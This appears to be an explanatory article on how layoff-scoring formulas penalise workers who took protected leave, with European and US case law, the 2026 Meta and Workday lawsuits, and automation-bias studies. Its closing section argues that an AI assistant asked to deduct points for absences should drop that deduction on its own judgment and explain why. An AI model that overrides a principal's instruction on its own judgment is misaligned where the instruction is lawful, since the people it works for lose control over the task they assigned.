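| Pace moved towards the average | 6.5% | 10.4% |
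| Average or top score for everyone who was away | 0% | 11% |

The drawback is that the company compares workers over different periods. A salesperson's record from before a leave may date from a boom, while colleagues' records cover the slump that caused the layoff. Dividing a worker's output each week by the team's average for that week corrects for most of the difference. A worker who resolved 40 requests in a week when the team averaged 50 gets 0.8, whenever that week was.

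A worker may have no usage record from before the leave, for example if the leave began in February and the company introduced its AI coding assistant in March.

### Reusing the last rating

An employer cannot divide a manager's rating of a worker by weeks worked, so if the worker has no rating for a period of leave, the employer might reuse the one from before it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Riežniece* judgment (2013) is the main European ruling on this practice in layoffs.

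Nadežda Riežniece was an adviser in the legal section of Latvia's Rural Support Service, a government agency. She was on parental leave from November 2007 to May 2009. In 2009 the agency abolished one post like hers and assessed four people to decide who would lose it. It judged the two who had stayed at work, a man and a woman, on their work from February 2008 to February 2009, but it judged Riežniece and another woman on parental leave on their last annual appraisals before their leave.

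Riežniece's earlier assessment dated from 2006 and used five criteria. The 2009 assessment used eight, three of them new, and ignored two of the old ones. Her overall mark was lower than in 2006, and she finished last. The other woman on leave tied for the top mark with the woman who had stayed at work.

On 7 May the agency offered Riežniece a post in its information department, which she accepted at once. On 26 May it told her that this post was also being cut, and she lost her job.

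The Court held that an employer may assess someone on parental leave, and may dismiss them, as long as the leave isn't the reason. It accepted an imperfect comparison over two different periods, because people on leave have no recent work to judge. But if considerably more women than men take parental leave, a method that puts leave-takers at a disadvantage is indirect sex discrimination. To avoid this, the assessment must cover everyone whose job is at risk and judge them all by exactly the same criteria, none of which may require physical presence.

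The last condition matters most for software. Login counts, keystrokes and days of AI-tool use over a recent period require a person to be at work, so an employer in the EU would struggle to justify using them for a pool that includes people on parental leave.

The Dutch government argued that Riežniece was worse off anyway because her colleagues had gained another year of experience. The Court replied that experience makes better work possible but doesn't guarantee it. That answer is reasonable for work that changes little, like legal advice, but less convincing where the job changed during the leave, because a rating from before the change is weak evidence of how well the person would do the job now.

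The Court also said an employer doesn't meet its duty to offer a returning parent an equivalent job if it offers one it knows it is about to abolish. It left the facts to the Latvian courts. In August 2013 the Supreme Court of Latvia cancelled the judgment against Riežniece and ordered a new hearing (*The regional court will have to re-assess the case about dismissal*, 2013). The Supreme Court found it contradictory that the agency had created a new post for her while it was rapidly cutting others.

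Doyle Clayton's *Redundancy Selection and Parental Leave* (2013), a note by a UK law firm, warns that employers may not discover until after an assessment that their criteria disadvantage someone who was away. They might then switch to neutral criteria such as length of service, which can itself discriminate by age and sex. This worry is smaller when a formula sets the scores, because the employer can see its effects in a trial run before anyone loses a job.

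Old ratings also need converting, because an 80 from a year when managers gave an average of 75 is a weaker result than an 80 from a year when the average was 65. Comparing each rating with the average for its own year corrects for this. A manager can also reread the old appraisal against the new criteria, as long as they do the same for colleagues' records.

### Notional scores

Filling a blank with the department average lowered the support worker's score by 7.5 points in the earlier example. An employer that wants to be sure of not penalising leave may therefore give the absent worker the maximum score instead. In *Eversheds Legal Services Ltd v. De Belin* (2011), decided by the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal, a colleague lost his job because the employer had done this.

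In September 2008 the law firm Eversheds decided to keep only one of the two associates in a property team in Leeds. One of them, John de Belin, had worked at the firm for more than fourteen years. One criterion for choosing between them was "lock up", the time between doing a piece of work and receiving the client's payment. An average under 141 days earned 2 points and one over 161 days earned 0.5. De Belin's figure, measured on 31 July 2008, was 238 days, so he got 0.5.

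The other associate, Ms Reinholz, had been on maternity leave since February and had no client files to measure. The firm followed its general policy and gave her the full 2 points. She finished with 27.5 points to his 27.

Before he was dismissed, De Belin objected that Reinholz's figure at the end of 2007, the last convenient date before her leave, had been 260 days, which would also have earned 0.5. The firm answered that the law required it to protect her. He sued for sex discrimination and won about £123,000 in compensation.

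On appeal, the firm's lawyer argued that Reinholz might have earned the maximum score if she had stayed at work, so any lower score might have put her at a disadvantage because of her leave. The tribunal accepted that employers must sometimes treat women on maternity leave more favourably than their colleagues. But this treatment may go no further than is reasonably necessary to make up for the absence, and a male colleague who loses out because it goes further can claim discrimination.

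De Belin's side proposed three alternatives: dropping lock up for both candidates, giving Reinholz the average score of the others in the pool, or measuring both candidates as of the last date she was at work. The tribunal preferred the third, because the aim was to learn about each person's ability and an earlier date would do that about as well. On the remaining criteria, de Belin had 26.5 points and Reinholz 25.5, so any method that gave them equal scores for lock up would have kept him in the job. By the time of the appeal, the firm had switched to some form of averaging.

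The appeal tribunal upheld the finding of discrimination but disagreed about the compensation. Nine months after de Belin left, the firm made further job cuts, and Reinholz was among those dismissed. The lower tribunal should have considered whether de Belin would have lost his job then too.

The judges also discussed how much evidence an assessment needs. In *Thibault*, an earlier EU case, a French employer refused to assess a woman because maternity leave had kept her below the required six months at work that year. The EU court ruled that this was discrimination. She had worked 152 days, and the UK tribunal thought that a claim based on a single week's work would have been different. Neither court gave a minimum. An employer could set one by using the noise calculation to estimate how often chance would put a person with a given number of weeks of data below the cutoff.

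Giving an absent worker the maximum score is safest for the employer when it doesn't disadvantage anyone else, as in a bonus scheme without a fixed budget. A layoff has a fixed number of cuts, so every point given to one worker raises another's risk of being laid off.

### Dropping the measure, and knowing why someone was away

Dropping a measure means nobody loses points for something they had no chance to do. It suits measures that are recent or only loosely related to the job, such as the use of a new AI tool. But it shifts weight to the remaining measures. In the customer support formula, dropping the count of resolved requests raises the rating's share from 50% to 71%. If managers had given people lower ratings for the output they missed while on leave, the penalty could grow.

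Unless an employer drops the measure for everyone, it has to know who was on leave and when to fix the score. Some employers would rather not know, and the food delivery company Deliveroo defended its ranking of riders in Italy on roughly that ground. The Tribunale di Bologna rejected the defence in *Ordinanza Bologna*, an order of 31 December 2020 in a case brought by three trade unions.

Each Monday, riders booked their work sessions for the following week. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. One rider testified that the first group could book as many as 40 hours, the second 13 to 17, and the last only one or two. The statistics measured how often a rider had failed to log in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked session, and how often the rider was available at peak times, from 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays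 and Sundays. To log in, a rider had to be inside the delivery zone.

A Deliveroo rider who missed a session because of illness, a strike or a sick child lost standing just like one who didn't feel like working. Deliveroo said that its system had no information about the reasons for absences and took no account of them, which it considered appropriate for self-employed workers. The judge, Chiara Zompì, found the system potentially discriminatory because it ignored those reasons and so treated different situations alike.

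Deliveroo's own witness said that staff could correct a rider's statistics if an accident stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts or if the platform crashed. A program then simulated the missed sessions. The judge concluded from this that the company could correct for absences when it wanted to and had deliberately chosen not to in all other cases. Deliveroo never explained in detail how it calculated the statistics, and it failed to prove that the system was a necessary means to a legitimate aim.

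The judge found indirect discrimination, mainly against riders who went on strike, and awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had stopped using the system two months earlier, so the judge ordered it to publish the decision rather than change the ranking. Although the judge expressly called the discrimination indirect, Carinci's *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano* treats the case as direct discrimination on union grounds.

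The Deliveroo ruling was the first in Europe to question an algorithmic system for managing workers, according to *Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo* (Fernandez Sanchez, 2021). It comes from a single first-instance court and concerns shifts, not layoffs, but its reasoning applies easily to a layoff score. A company that excludes weeks of leave when it calculates sales bonuses, but not when it ranks staff for layoff, has shown that it could exclude them from the ranking too.

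### Is changing the list itself discrimination?

In the 1,000-worker example, switching from yearly totals to weekly pace saves the jobs of 38 leave-takers, and 38 other people are laid off instead. Some of those newly selected could argue that the employer changed the formula because of the sex or race of the people on the first layoff list. In the United States, the argument would rest on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the US Supreme Court (2009) decided five to four.

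New Haven gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain exam, 64% of White candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of White candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. If the city had used the results, it could not have considered any Black candidate for the posts then vacant. It discarded the results, and firefighters who had done well sued.

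The Court held that discarding results because of the race of the people who passed is disparate treatment, however good the intention. To justify it by the risk of a disparate-impact claim, an employer needs "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The Court rejected both the firefighters' argument that fear of such a claim is never an excuse and the city's argument that good faith is enough. New Haven did not meet the standard. Its pass rates were far below the four-fifths mark, but the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative.

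The Court distinguished this from designing a test, when an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair chance. Once it has set up a process and made its criteria clear, it may not throw out the results because of race without that strong evidence. The firefighters had also spent time and money preparing.

Some scholars read *Ricci v. DeStefano* to mean that an employer might not be allowed to correct an algorithm found to have a disparate impact. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, called that a misreading. Kim argued that *Ricci* concerned an adverse action against identifiable people because of their race, and that employers may still revise an algorithm for future use. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) adds that the Court did not object to the exam designers' efforts to reduce bias, which included oversampling minority firefighters when they analysed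 the jobs. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about designing and vetting a screening system in advance.

A draft layoff list falls between these situations. Nobody studied for it, and if the employer has announced nothing, nobody is relying on it. But the employer already has the names and can see exactly who would lose their job under a different formula. That makes changing the formula look more like acting against identifiable people than revising a hiring tool for future applicants.

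Correcting for leave still seems safe in most cases. The employer makes the change because of leave, and men who took leave benefit too. The *Ricci* standard would also be easier to meet than it was for New Haven, since weekly pace is a better measure than the yearly total. An employer that swapped nine women for nine men on the finished list would have neither defence. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex.

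A company is open to challenge if it keeps testing formulas until the numbers look right. Suppose an analyst tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap between women and men. Each version may be neutral, but the analyst chose among them because of the sex of the people on the list, and a plaintiff would say so. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, add that developers can game such comparisons when a company uses them as design targets, and that a formula can match the groups' rates without being fair to the people in them. In the example, the company could equalise the rates for women and men by adding points for something unrelated to leave, and still lay off nearly half the leave-takers.

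An employer that never searches for a less discriminatory alternative also takes a risk, because a worker can win by showing that it refused one. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to search before they adopt a model. Records of a search can help the employer, but the paper notes that a rejected model could also be evidence that the company knew of a better one.

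The employer can reduce both risks by deciding how to treat absences before it compares the list by sex or race, and by writing down its reason, that the score should measure how someone works when they are at work. If the comparison still shows a gap, the employer should look for a criterion that measures the job badly and fix it for everyone. Once it has announced the criteria or told people whether they are staying, *Ricci* becomes a much more serious obstacle to changing them, because people who thought they were safe now have something to lose.

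## What has happened when workers sued?

Two lawsuits, *Doe v. Meta* over a layoff and *Mobley v. Workday* over hiring, come closest to testing whether software penalises people for time away from work. No court has found in either case that the software discriminated. The rulings so far mostly settle what workers may allege, where they must bring their claims and how much information they get to see.

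### The complaint against Meta

Twenty-six current and former employees sued Meta as Doe 1 to Doe 26 in a federal court in northern California on 13 July 2026. Meta had selected all of them for its 20 May layoff. Carrier Management (2026) describes the case as apparently the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

In *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, Wiessner reports that the workers allege Meta drew on several internal systems. These included Metamate, the company's AI assistant; a "second brain", trained by employees, that tracked their communications and documents; and a system that produced a productivity score from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. The workers also allege that Meta had made AI use a core measure of performance through a programme called Checkpoint, and that its dashboards kept counting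 while people were on approved leave.

The lawyers argue that recording absences as reduced performance "falls more heavily on women than on men" (Fortune, 2026), because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. The 26 plaintiffs' cases can't establish this on their own, because all the plaintiffs had sought or taken protected leave or an accommodation, and their selection doesn't show how often Meta selected such people. Measuring that requires counting the leave-takers among the roughly 8,000 people who lost their jobs and among those who stayed, and only Meta has those figures.

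The workers didn't ask the court to make that count. They had signed agreements to take disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury, and had already filed individual claims there. They asked the court only to stop Meta from ending their jobs in the meantime. The table shows where the main disputes stood after the hearing on 24 August.

| Dispute | The workers allege | Meta answers | The judge |
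|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | AI systems scored, ranked and selected staff | Business leaders chose, using criteria set beforehand, and AI played no part | Found that the workers had no evidence to rebut Meta, whose witnesses still had to be tested in arbitration |
| Activity monitoring | Data from a monitoring tool fed the selection | The tool started on 22 April, after selection was well underway, and neither HR nor business leaders could see its data | No finding |
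| AI use | Usage scores fell during leave and affected reviews | AI use was not a criterion for selection or a basis for reviews | No finding |
| Leave | The scores counted leave as low productivity | Leave was not a criterion, and decision-makers could not look it up | No finding |

### Why the judge refused an emergency order

The workers first asked for a temporary restraining order, which lasts only until the court can hold a fuller hearing. A preliminary injunction can last until the dispute ends. To get either order, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair.

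Judge William Orrick refused the restraining order on 17 July. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that the workers named five harms: losing health insurance, protected leave, unvested shares, visas, and any chance to undo the layoff once Meta had completed it. Orrick held that an arbitrator could make up for four of them with damages, back pay or similar remedies.

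Orrick thought that the loss of a visa, by contrast, was likely to be irreparable harm. Four of the plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the United States. He still refused the order, because he did not think the balance of hardship and the public interest favoured the workers, but he told Meta to explain under oath why it had selected those four.

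Orrick also found "serious questions going to the merits" of the workers' claims. In the Ninth Circuit, this is a lower standard than a likelihood of winning, and a plaintiff who meets only the lower standard has to show that the balance of hardship tips sharply their way. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) reports that the workers' lawyers called the finding confirmation that the core of the case was moving forward, but that overstates what Orrick found.

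The workers had almost no evidence on the central question of whether Meta had used AI at all. Orrick observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", and Wiessner reports that Orrick felt bound to take Meta at its word because the workers could not contradict it. Orrick added that the arbitrations would need an exchange of evidence to test whether Meta's witnesses were credible.

### Meta's sworn account

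Meta answered on 23 July with a declaration by Linh Doan, an HR director, which CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* describes. Doan swore that AI "did not select anyone for termination", did not assist anyone who did, and did not calculate performance scores or rank employees. Leaders had to choose whom to lay off using one or more of eight criteria: job level, past performance, latest rating, length of service, location, job function, specialised skills, and position in the management hierarchy.

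Doan gave a reason for each visa holder:

- Doe 4, a scientist on parental leave, had a 2025 rating of "Consistently Met Expectations", which was lower than those of the colleagues Meta kept.
- Doe 26, also a scientist, had returned from parental leave less than two weeks before Meta notified her. Meta selected her by job level and past performance, and cut nearly 40% of her team.
- Doe 9, a designer with an approved accommodation, lacked specialised experience that the business had come to need.
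- Doe 15, an engineer, had a rating of "Met Most Expectations", which Meta treats as below standard and says it gave before his health condition and leave request.

The dates help Meta in at least one case, because a rating that a manager gave before an illness can't reflect the absence that followed. The same may be true of Doe 4, if his leave began only in 2026. If either scientist was away during a year that the ratings covered, the question is whether the manager rated the work the scientist did or lowered the rating for work the scientist missed.

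Doan also said that Meta kept 13 people in Doe 4's group who were on leave or had recently taken it, but the declaration as reported doesn't give the number of leave-takers dismissed. The termination rate among them would be 7% if Meta dismissed one and 50% if it dismissed 13. Doan added that Meta judged everyone "uniformly", whether or not they had taken leave. That answers a charge of deliberate bias, but applying an unadjusted yearly total to everyone penalises people who were away.

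CXM also notes that Doan doesn't say in the declaration whether workers' use of AI tools affected their ratings. Wiessner reported the day before Doan signed it that Meta had denied using AI adoption in performance reviews, but Meta apparently didn't repeat that denial in the sworn statement that the judge ordered.

Whether the ratings made allowance for leave matters more than whether a program picked the names, because ratings that didn't would penalize workers who took leave even if nobody used an AI tool in the layoff. The workers could therefore lose the argument about AI and still have a good claim about the ratings. Holland & Hart told employers that nothing has been proved in the suit yet, and that the useful question is what their "neutral" metrics measure.

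### The hearing of 24 August

Meta opposed the longer injunction on 10 August. It argued that every remedy the workers wanted was available in their arbitrations, and that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026).

Two weeks later Orrick said the workers were unlikely to get it. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the record had not convinced Orrick that the workers would probably succeed. Orrick thought their claims, including a request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions, probably belonged in arbitration. This is consistent with his July finding, since a claim can raise serious questions without being likely to win.

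At most, the injunction would have protected the workers' jobs during the arbitrations. It was always up to the arbitrators to decide whether Meta's account is true.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor's liability

The other case is older and has gone much further. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and every employer had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

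Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers and that it wasn't one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case on that ground, because Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". But she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate.

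The reasoning carries over to layoffs, since choosing whom to dismiss is an employer's job just as choosing whom to hire is. A vendor whose model decides which 100 people go would be in much the same position as Workday. The maker of a spreadsheet program would not, because the employer still does the choosing. A general chatbot is a harder case. Its developer hasn't agreed to select anyone, which weighs against treating the developer as the employer's agent, but the chatbot may return a finished list of names. Whether or not the developer is an agent, the employer remains liable for its own decision.

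In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The standard at that stage is lenient, and Lin decided only that the applicants were similar enough to notify together, without deciding whether the software had treated them unlawfully.

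The order most relevant to proxies, from June 2026, let a disability claim based on employment gaps and medical leave proceed. That claim is close to the Meta workers' theory. An eight-month gap on a résumé, like a low keystroke total, isn't a record of illness, but people with serious health conditions are more likely to have such a gap.

In letting the claim proceed, the judge decided only that the facts alleged would break the law if they were true. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's software takes account of gaps, that doing so lowers the scores of disabled applicants, and that the lower scores kept them from being hired. An employer or vendor could then try to show that recent experience matters for the work. The order also did not settle how a court should treat time away in a layoff, where the employer usually knows the reason for the absence, information that an applicant-screening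 tool usually lacks.

Workday denies the allegations, and the case was still pending in late July 2026. By then Lin had upheld the ruling that kept the company's bias tests confidential, so the plaintiffs will have to prove how the software behaves with other evidence.

### Does it matter that people made the decision?

Employers accused of using a biased score often reply that a person made the final decision. They usually concede that managers had a score but say the managers used their own judgement. Meta goes further and says that AI had no part in the selection, which would defeat the claim about AI if the arbitrators believe it.

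The Supreme Court dealt with a human version of this problem in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. The head of HR, who had no hostility to reservists, read his file and fired him. Staub complained that the first supervisor had made up the grounds for the warning, but the head of HR did not check with that supervisor.

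A jury awarded him $57,640. The appeals court overturned the verdict because the head of HR had not simply relied on the supervisors, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intends the act to cause an adverse job action, and the act helps cause the dismissal. An independent review doesn't automatically protect the employer. If the review takes the biased report into account, the employer has to establish that the dismissal was, "apart from the supervisor's recommendation, entirely justified".

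Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory, after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts from a fire. *Staub* concerned a law protecting people in military service, but the Court noted that the law was similar to Title VII, and courts have since applied the theory to other employment laws. In *Marshall v. Rawlings Co.* (2017), the Sixth Circuit applied it to a claim by a worker who had taken FMLA leave.

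The theory fits a layoff score when a manager has corrupted one of its inputs. Suppose a manager lowers a woman's rating because she took maternity leave, the software gives that rating half the weight in her score, and an executive who has never met her approves the layoff list. The executive's good faith wouldn't protect the employer from liability. But the worker would have to show that the manager meant to harm her employment, and a court might find that a rating from two years earlier was too remote a cause of the layoff.

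*Staub* fits badly when nobody was biased and the formula only counted yearly output, because software has no hostility to pass on. A worker in that position needs a claim that doesn't depend on motive, such as disparate impact or, in the Ninth Circuit, a claim under the FMLA's ban on treating leave as a negative factor. Relying on human judgement doesn't exempt an employer from disparate-impact claims either, because the Supreme Court held in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that workers can bring them against managers' subjective decisions. The employer can still argue that the score didn't change who lost their job, which is a question of fact.

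### How far do people follow a biased recommendation?

Experiments suggest that reviewers often follow biased AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races in 16 occupations, with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of every race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who thought they were poor or unimportant.

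In the 1,000-worker example, 38 leave-takers on the list would have kept their jobs under a ranking by pace. If managers accepted nine in ten of the list's mistakes, 34 of those 38 would still lose their jobs. Real managers know their staff, which should help. But the participants saw only five candidates at a time, and a manager with a list of 100 names may have less time for each.

Expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right and very experienced ones 46%. The errors had nothing to do with race or sex, and the scans are much harder to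 judge than a leave record, but the study shows how readily trained people give up a correct answer.

The form of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about someone in a mental health crisis, and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice from the model, participants showed no bias by race or religion. Instructions from a biased model made them more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same model only flagged a risk of violence. A layoff tool that reports "away 12 weeks, pace 98" may therefore leave managers freer to judge for themselves than one that ranks the same person 70th from the bottom.

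The evidence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands about renewing teachers' contracts, a decision closer to a layoff than hiring is. Participants followed a poor score from an algorithm no more often than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they followed poor scores more readily when the scores matched an ethnic stereotype. That pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more careful after a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm shook the Dutch government shortly before.

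Reviewers can evidently resist a biased score, but an employer shouldn't get credit merely for holding a review. Better evidence is how often managers changed the list, and whether their changes removed or added workers who had taken leave.

### Why there are so few cases

Lawyers have predicted a wave of lawsuits over AI at work for years, but it hasn't come yet. One reason is that workers rarely know how their employer reached a decision. Laid-off workers learn the date and the severance terms, but usually not the criteria, their score or which colleagues ranked just above them. The Meta workers' lawyers resorted to a public appeal for current and former staff who knew how the company had used AI. "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information," they said.

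Workers who sue can normally get evidence through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. But they must first allege enough facts to reach discovery, and many have none to allege.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, relies partly on a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Black reports that the job applicants who sued accuse the company of collecting data about them without consent and using AI to turn it into profiles for employers. The Act treats some files that outside firms compile about people much like credit reports. It covers reports used to judge people for "employment, promotion, reassignment or retention", and an employer has to give the person a copy before acting on one. If a court accepts the applicants' argument, a vendor's layoff score could fall under the same rule, and a worker would see it before losing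 the job. The rule would not cover a score that an employer computes itself from its own records, because no outside firm reports anything.

### Arbitration and its effect on proxy claims

The other reason is arbitration. *The growing use of mandatory arbitration* (Colvin, 2018) estimated that 56% of non-union private-sector workers in the United States, about 60 million people, had to take legal disputes with their employer to arbitration. The Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) that such agreements may also require workers to bring their claims individually rather than as a group. The Workday case is in open court because the company has no such agreements with the people who apply for jobs with its customers.

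Meta's arbitration agreements, like many others, let either side ask a court to block an irreversible step while arbitration is pending. Employers usually use that exception against staff who leave with trade secrets or clients. Using it to stop a layoff was unusual, and it got the workers two hearings and a sworn statement from Meta that would otherwise have stayed private.

Individual hearings are a particular problem when the harm is visible only across a group. In the 1,000-worker example, a worker who took leave would need the records of all 1,000 people, and an arbitrator hearing one person's claim may consider that excessive. Twenty-six arbitrators could each decide this differently. If one worker did obtain the figures, confidentiality could keep them from the rest. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who isn't involved in the Meta case, told Wiessner that even someone who proves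 a system discriminatory has "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

Employers answer that arbitration is faster and cheaper, and that it helps workers whose claims are too small to interest a lawyer. The company usually pays most of the fees. A private hearing also keeps a worker's medical history out of public records, which is a benefit in a case about illness. *Fairer, Faster, Better* (2019), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, reported that employees won 32% of arbitrations and 11% of court cases, and that arbitration took an average of 569 days, compared with 665 in court.

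By contrast, Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) found that employees won 21% of the arbitrations that reached a decision, compared with about 36% of federal employment trials. The studies disagree largely because they compare arbitration with different sets of court cases. Colvin's court figure covers only trials, which few cases reach, while the Chamber's also includes cases that a judge threw out earlier, which lowers the workers' success rate. Neither study can show whether similar claims would do better in arbitration or in court, because workers' lawyers are choosy about which cases they take to court.

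In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), California's Supreme Court held that workers who arbitrate claims under the state's discrimination law must get adequate discovery, a written decision and every remedy a court could give. California also requires arbitration providers to publish basic results, including the employer's name, so outsiders may eventually learn how many Meta workers won, though not what the evidence showed.

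Workers can also file many arbitration claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of more than $9 million in fees. If a few thousand of the people Meta laid off filed individual claims, the company might prefer one court case to paying such fees.

The employers' argument that individual arbitration is fast and cheap is reasonable for a dispute over one person's unpaid bonus or one manager's remark. It is much weaker for a layoff formula, because every worker needs the same evidence and collecting it 26 times is neither fast nor cheap. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that the EEOC isn't bound by arbitration agreements it didn't sign, so it could sue in court on behalf of all the workers. But the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact, so it no longer brings claims of this kind.

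### The age lists

Workers aged 40 or over get some data without suing. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 makes a waiver of age claims in a group layoff valid only if the employer gives workers the job titles and ages of both the people selected and those kept. The employer must also say in writing which unit it chose from, and workers have seven days after signing to change their minds.

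The EEOC's regulation, 29 CFR 1625.22, requires employers to list individual ages, so a company can't hide a pattern in bands such as 40 to 59. It doesn't require names. An employer that gets the list wrong can't enforce the waiver. In *Kruchowski v. Weyerhaeuser* (2006), a paper company told workers it had chosen from all the salaried staff at a mill, when it had considered only those who reported to the mill manager. The Tenth Circuit held the waivers of age claims invalid. Under *Oubre v. Entergy* (1998), a worker with a defective waiver can sue for age discrimination without first returning the severance pay.

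A short layoff list can be enough to raise suspicion. Suppose the 50-person customer support department has 20 people aged 50 or over and cuts ten jobs, eight of them held by people in that age group. A lawyer can work out in the first meeting that, if age had nothing to do with the choice, eight or more people from that group would be on the list by chance in about one in 170 such layoffs.

The list doesn't include the scores or workers' sex, disability or leave. The statute also requires the employer to disclose "eligibility factors", but courts have disagreed about whether these include the criteria for choosing people. Workers don't get the list if the employer doesn't ask for a waiver, and those under 40 have no right to it.

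The waiver usually covers more than age claims. Workers can release past FMLA claims without receiving a list of ages and job titles, and a defect in the age disclosure generally doesn't revive those claims. Someone returning from medical leave may therefore sign away a leave claim before learning that half the people who took leave were also selected for layoff. In a small department, colleagues could work that out from the disclosure, because the ages and job titles usually identify who was laid off, and they will remember who had been on leave.

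## Should an AI assistant tell the employer that a selection criterion is legally risky?

An AI assistant that ranks staff for a layoff often handles the criteria and the staff records before anyone has looked at the two together. If a criterion is legally risky, the assistant should nearly always tell the person who assigned the task. If the criterion plainly counts protected leave against people, the assistant should also omit that part from the ranking and say so.

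Suppose a personnel analyst has to choose ten jobs to cut from a 50-person customer support department. The analyst gives an AI assistant the staff file and the department's usual formula, which already counts resolved requests per week worked. The analyst asks the assistant to rank everyone and subtract 0.2 points for each day absent in the past two years.

A worker who scored 72 and took twelve weeks of medical leave, or 60 working days, drops to 60. Making up those 12 points would take a rating 24 points higher, which is impossible because the worker's rating is already 80 out of 100. A colleague who missed five days with colds loses one point. If five of the 50 workers took twelve weeks of leave, and scores have a standard deviation of 10, the absence deduction puts about three of the five on the layoff list of ten. Without the deduction, about one of them would be on it.

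Suppose the analyst instead asks for a ranking by total requests resolved in the past year, without mentioning absence. This request does slightly more damage, even though it sounds milder. If output varies as much as in the 1,000-worker example, between three and four of the five leave-takers end up on the list.

The two requests differ mainly in what the assistant can know from the instruction alone. One instruction states a deduction for leave, and federal law bars employers from using family or medical leave as a negative factor. A yearly total does harm only if someone was away, so the assistant has to check the file for absences. Courts disagree about when using such a total breaks the law.

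### Six ways to respond

| Response | What the analyst gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank as asked, without comment | The list with the deduction | The analyst may never notice the problem |
| Rank as asked and flag | The same list and a warning | People can pass on the list without the warning |
| Ask first | A question about the absence column | No list until someone answers |
| Offer a leave-neutral version | A list that deducts only for unprotected absences | The file may not separate the two |
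| Decline the deduction | A list based on the rest of the formula | Unjustified absences no longer count either |
| Decline the whole task | Nothing | The analyst does it in a spreadsheet |

Applying the deduction without comment is the worst option, because the analyst may assume that the software would have objected to anything improper. Dropping the deduction without mentioning it is hardly better, because the employer will have a list that its own formula doesn't produce and will struggle to explain it to a court. In an earlier version of the published rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) told them to be explicit when they can't carry out an instruction.

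When the criterion is the yearly total, the assistant can rank workers as asked and flag the legal risk. A flag is too weak for the deduction, because an analyst may copy ten names into an email and a director may approve them without seeing the warning.

The assistant can first ask the analyst whether the absence column includes medical, parental or other protected leave, and the answer settles most of the case. This works well when the analyst is available, but companies also run assistants on long jobs that nobody is watching, and the analyst may not know.

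Refusing the whole task is hard to defend. Most of the formula is unobjectionable, and the analyst could subtract a column in a spreadsheet in a minute and end up with the same list but no warning.

The assistant's best response is therefore to rank the staff without the deduction for absences, explain why at the top, and offer to deduct for unprotected absences if HR can separate them from the protected ones. The analyst then has a ranking to use straight away, and the version most likely to be passed on is the safer one.

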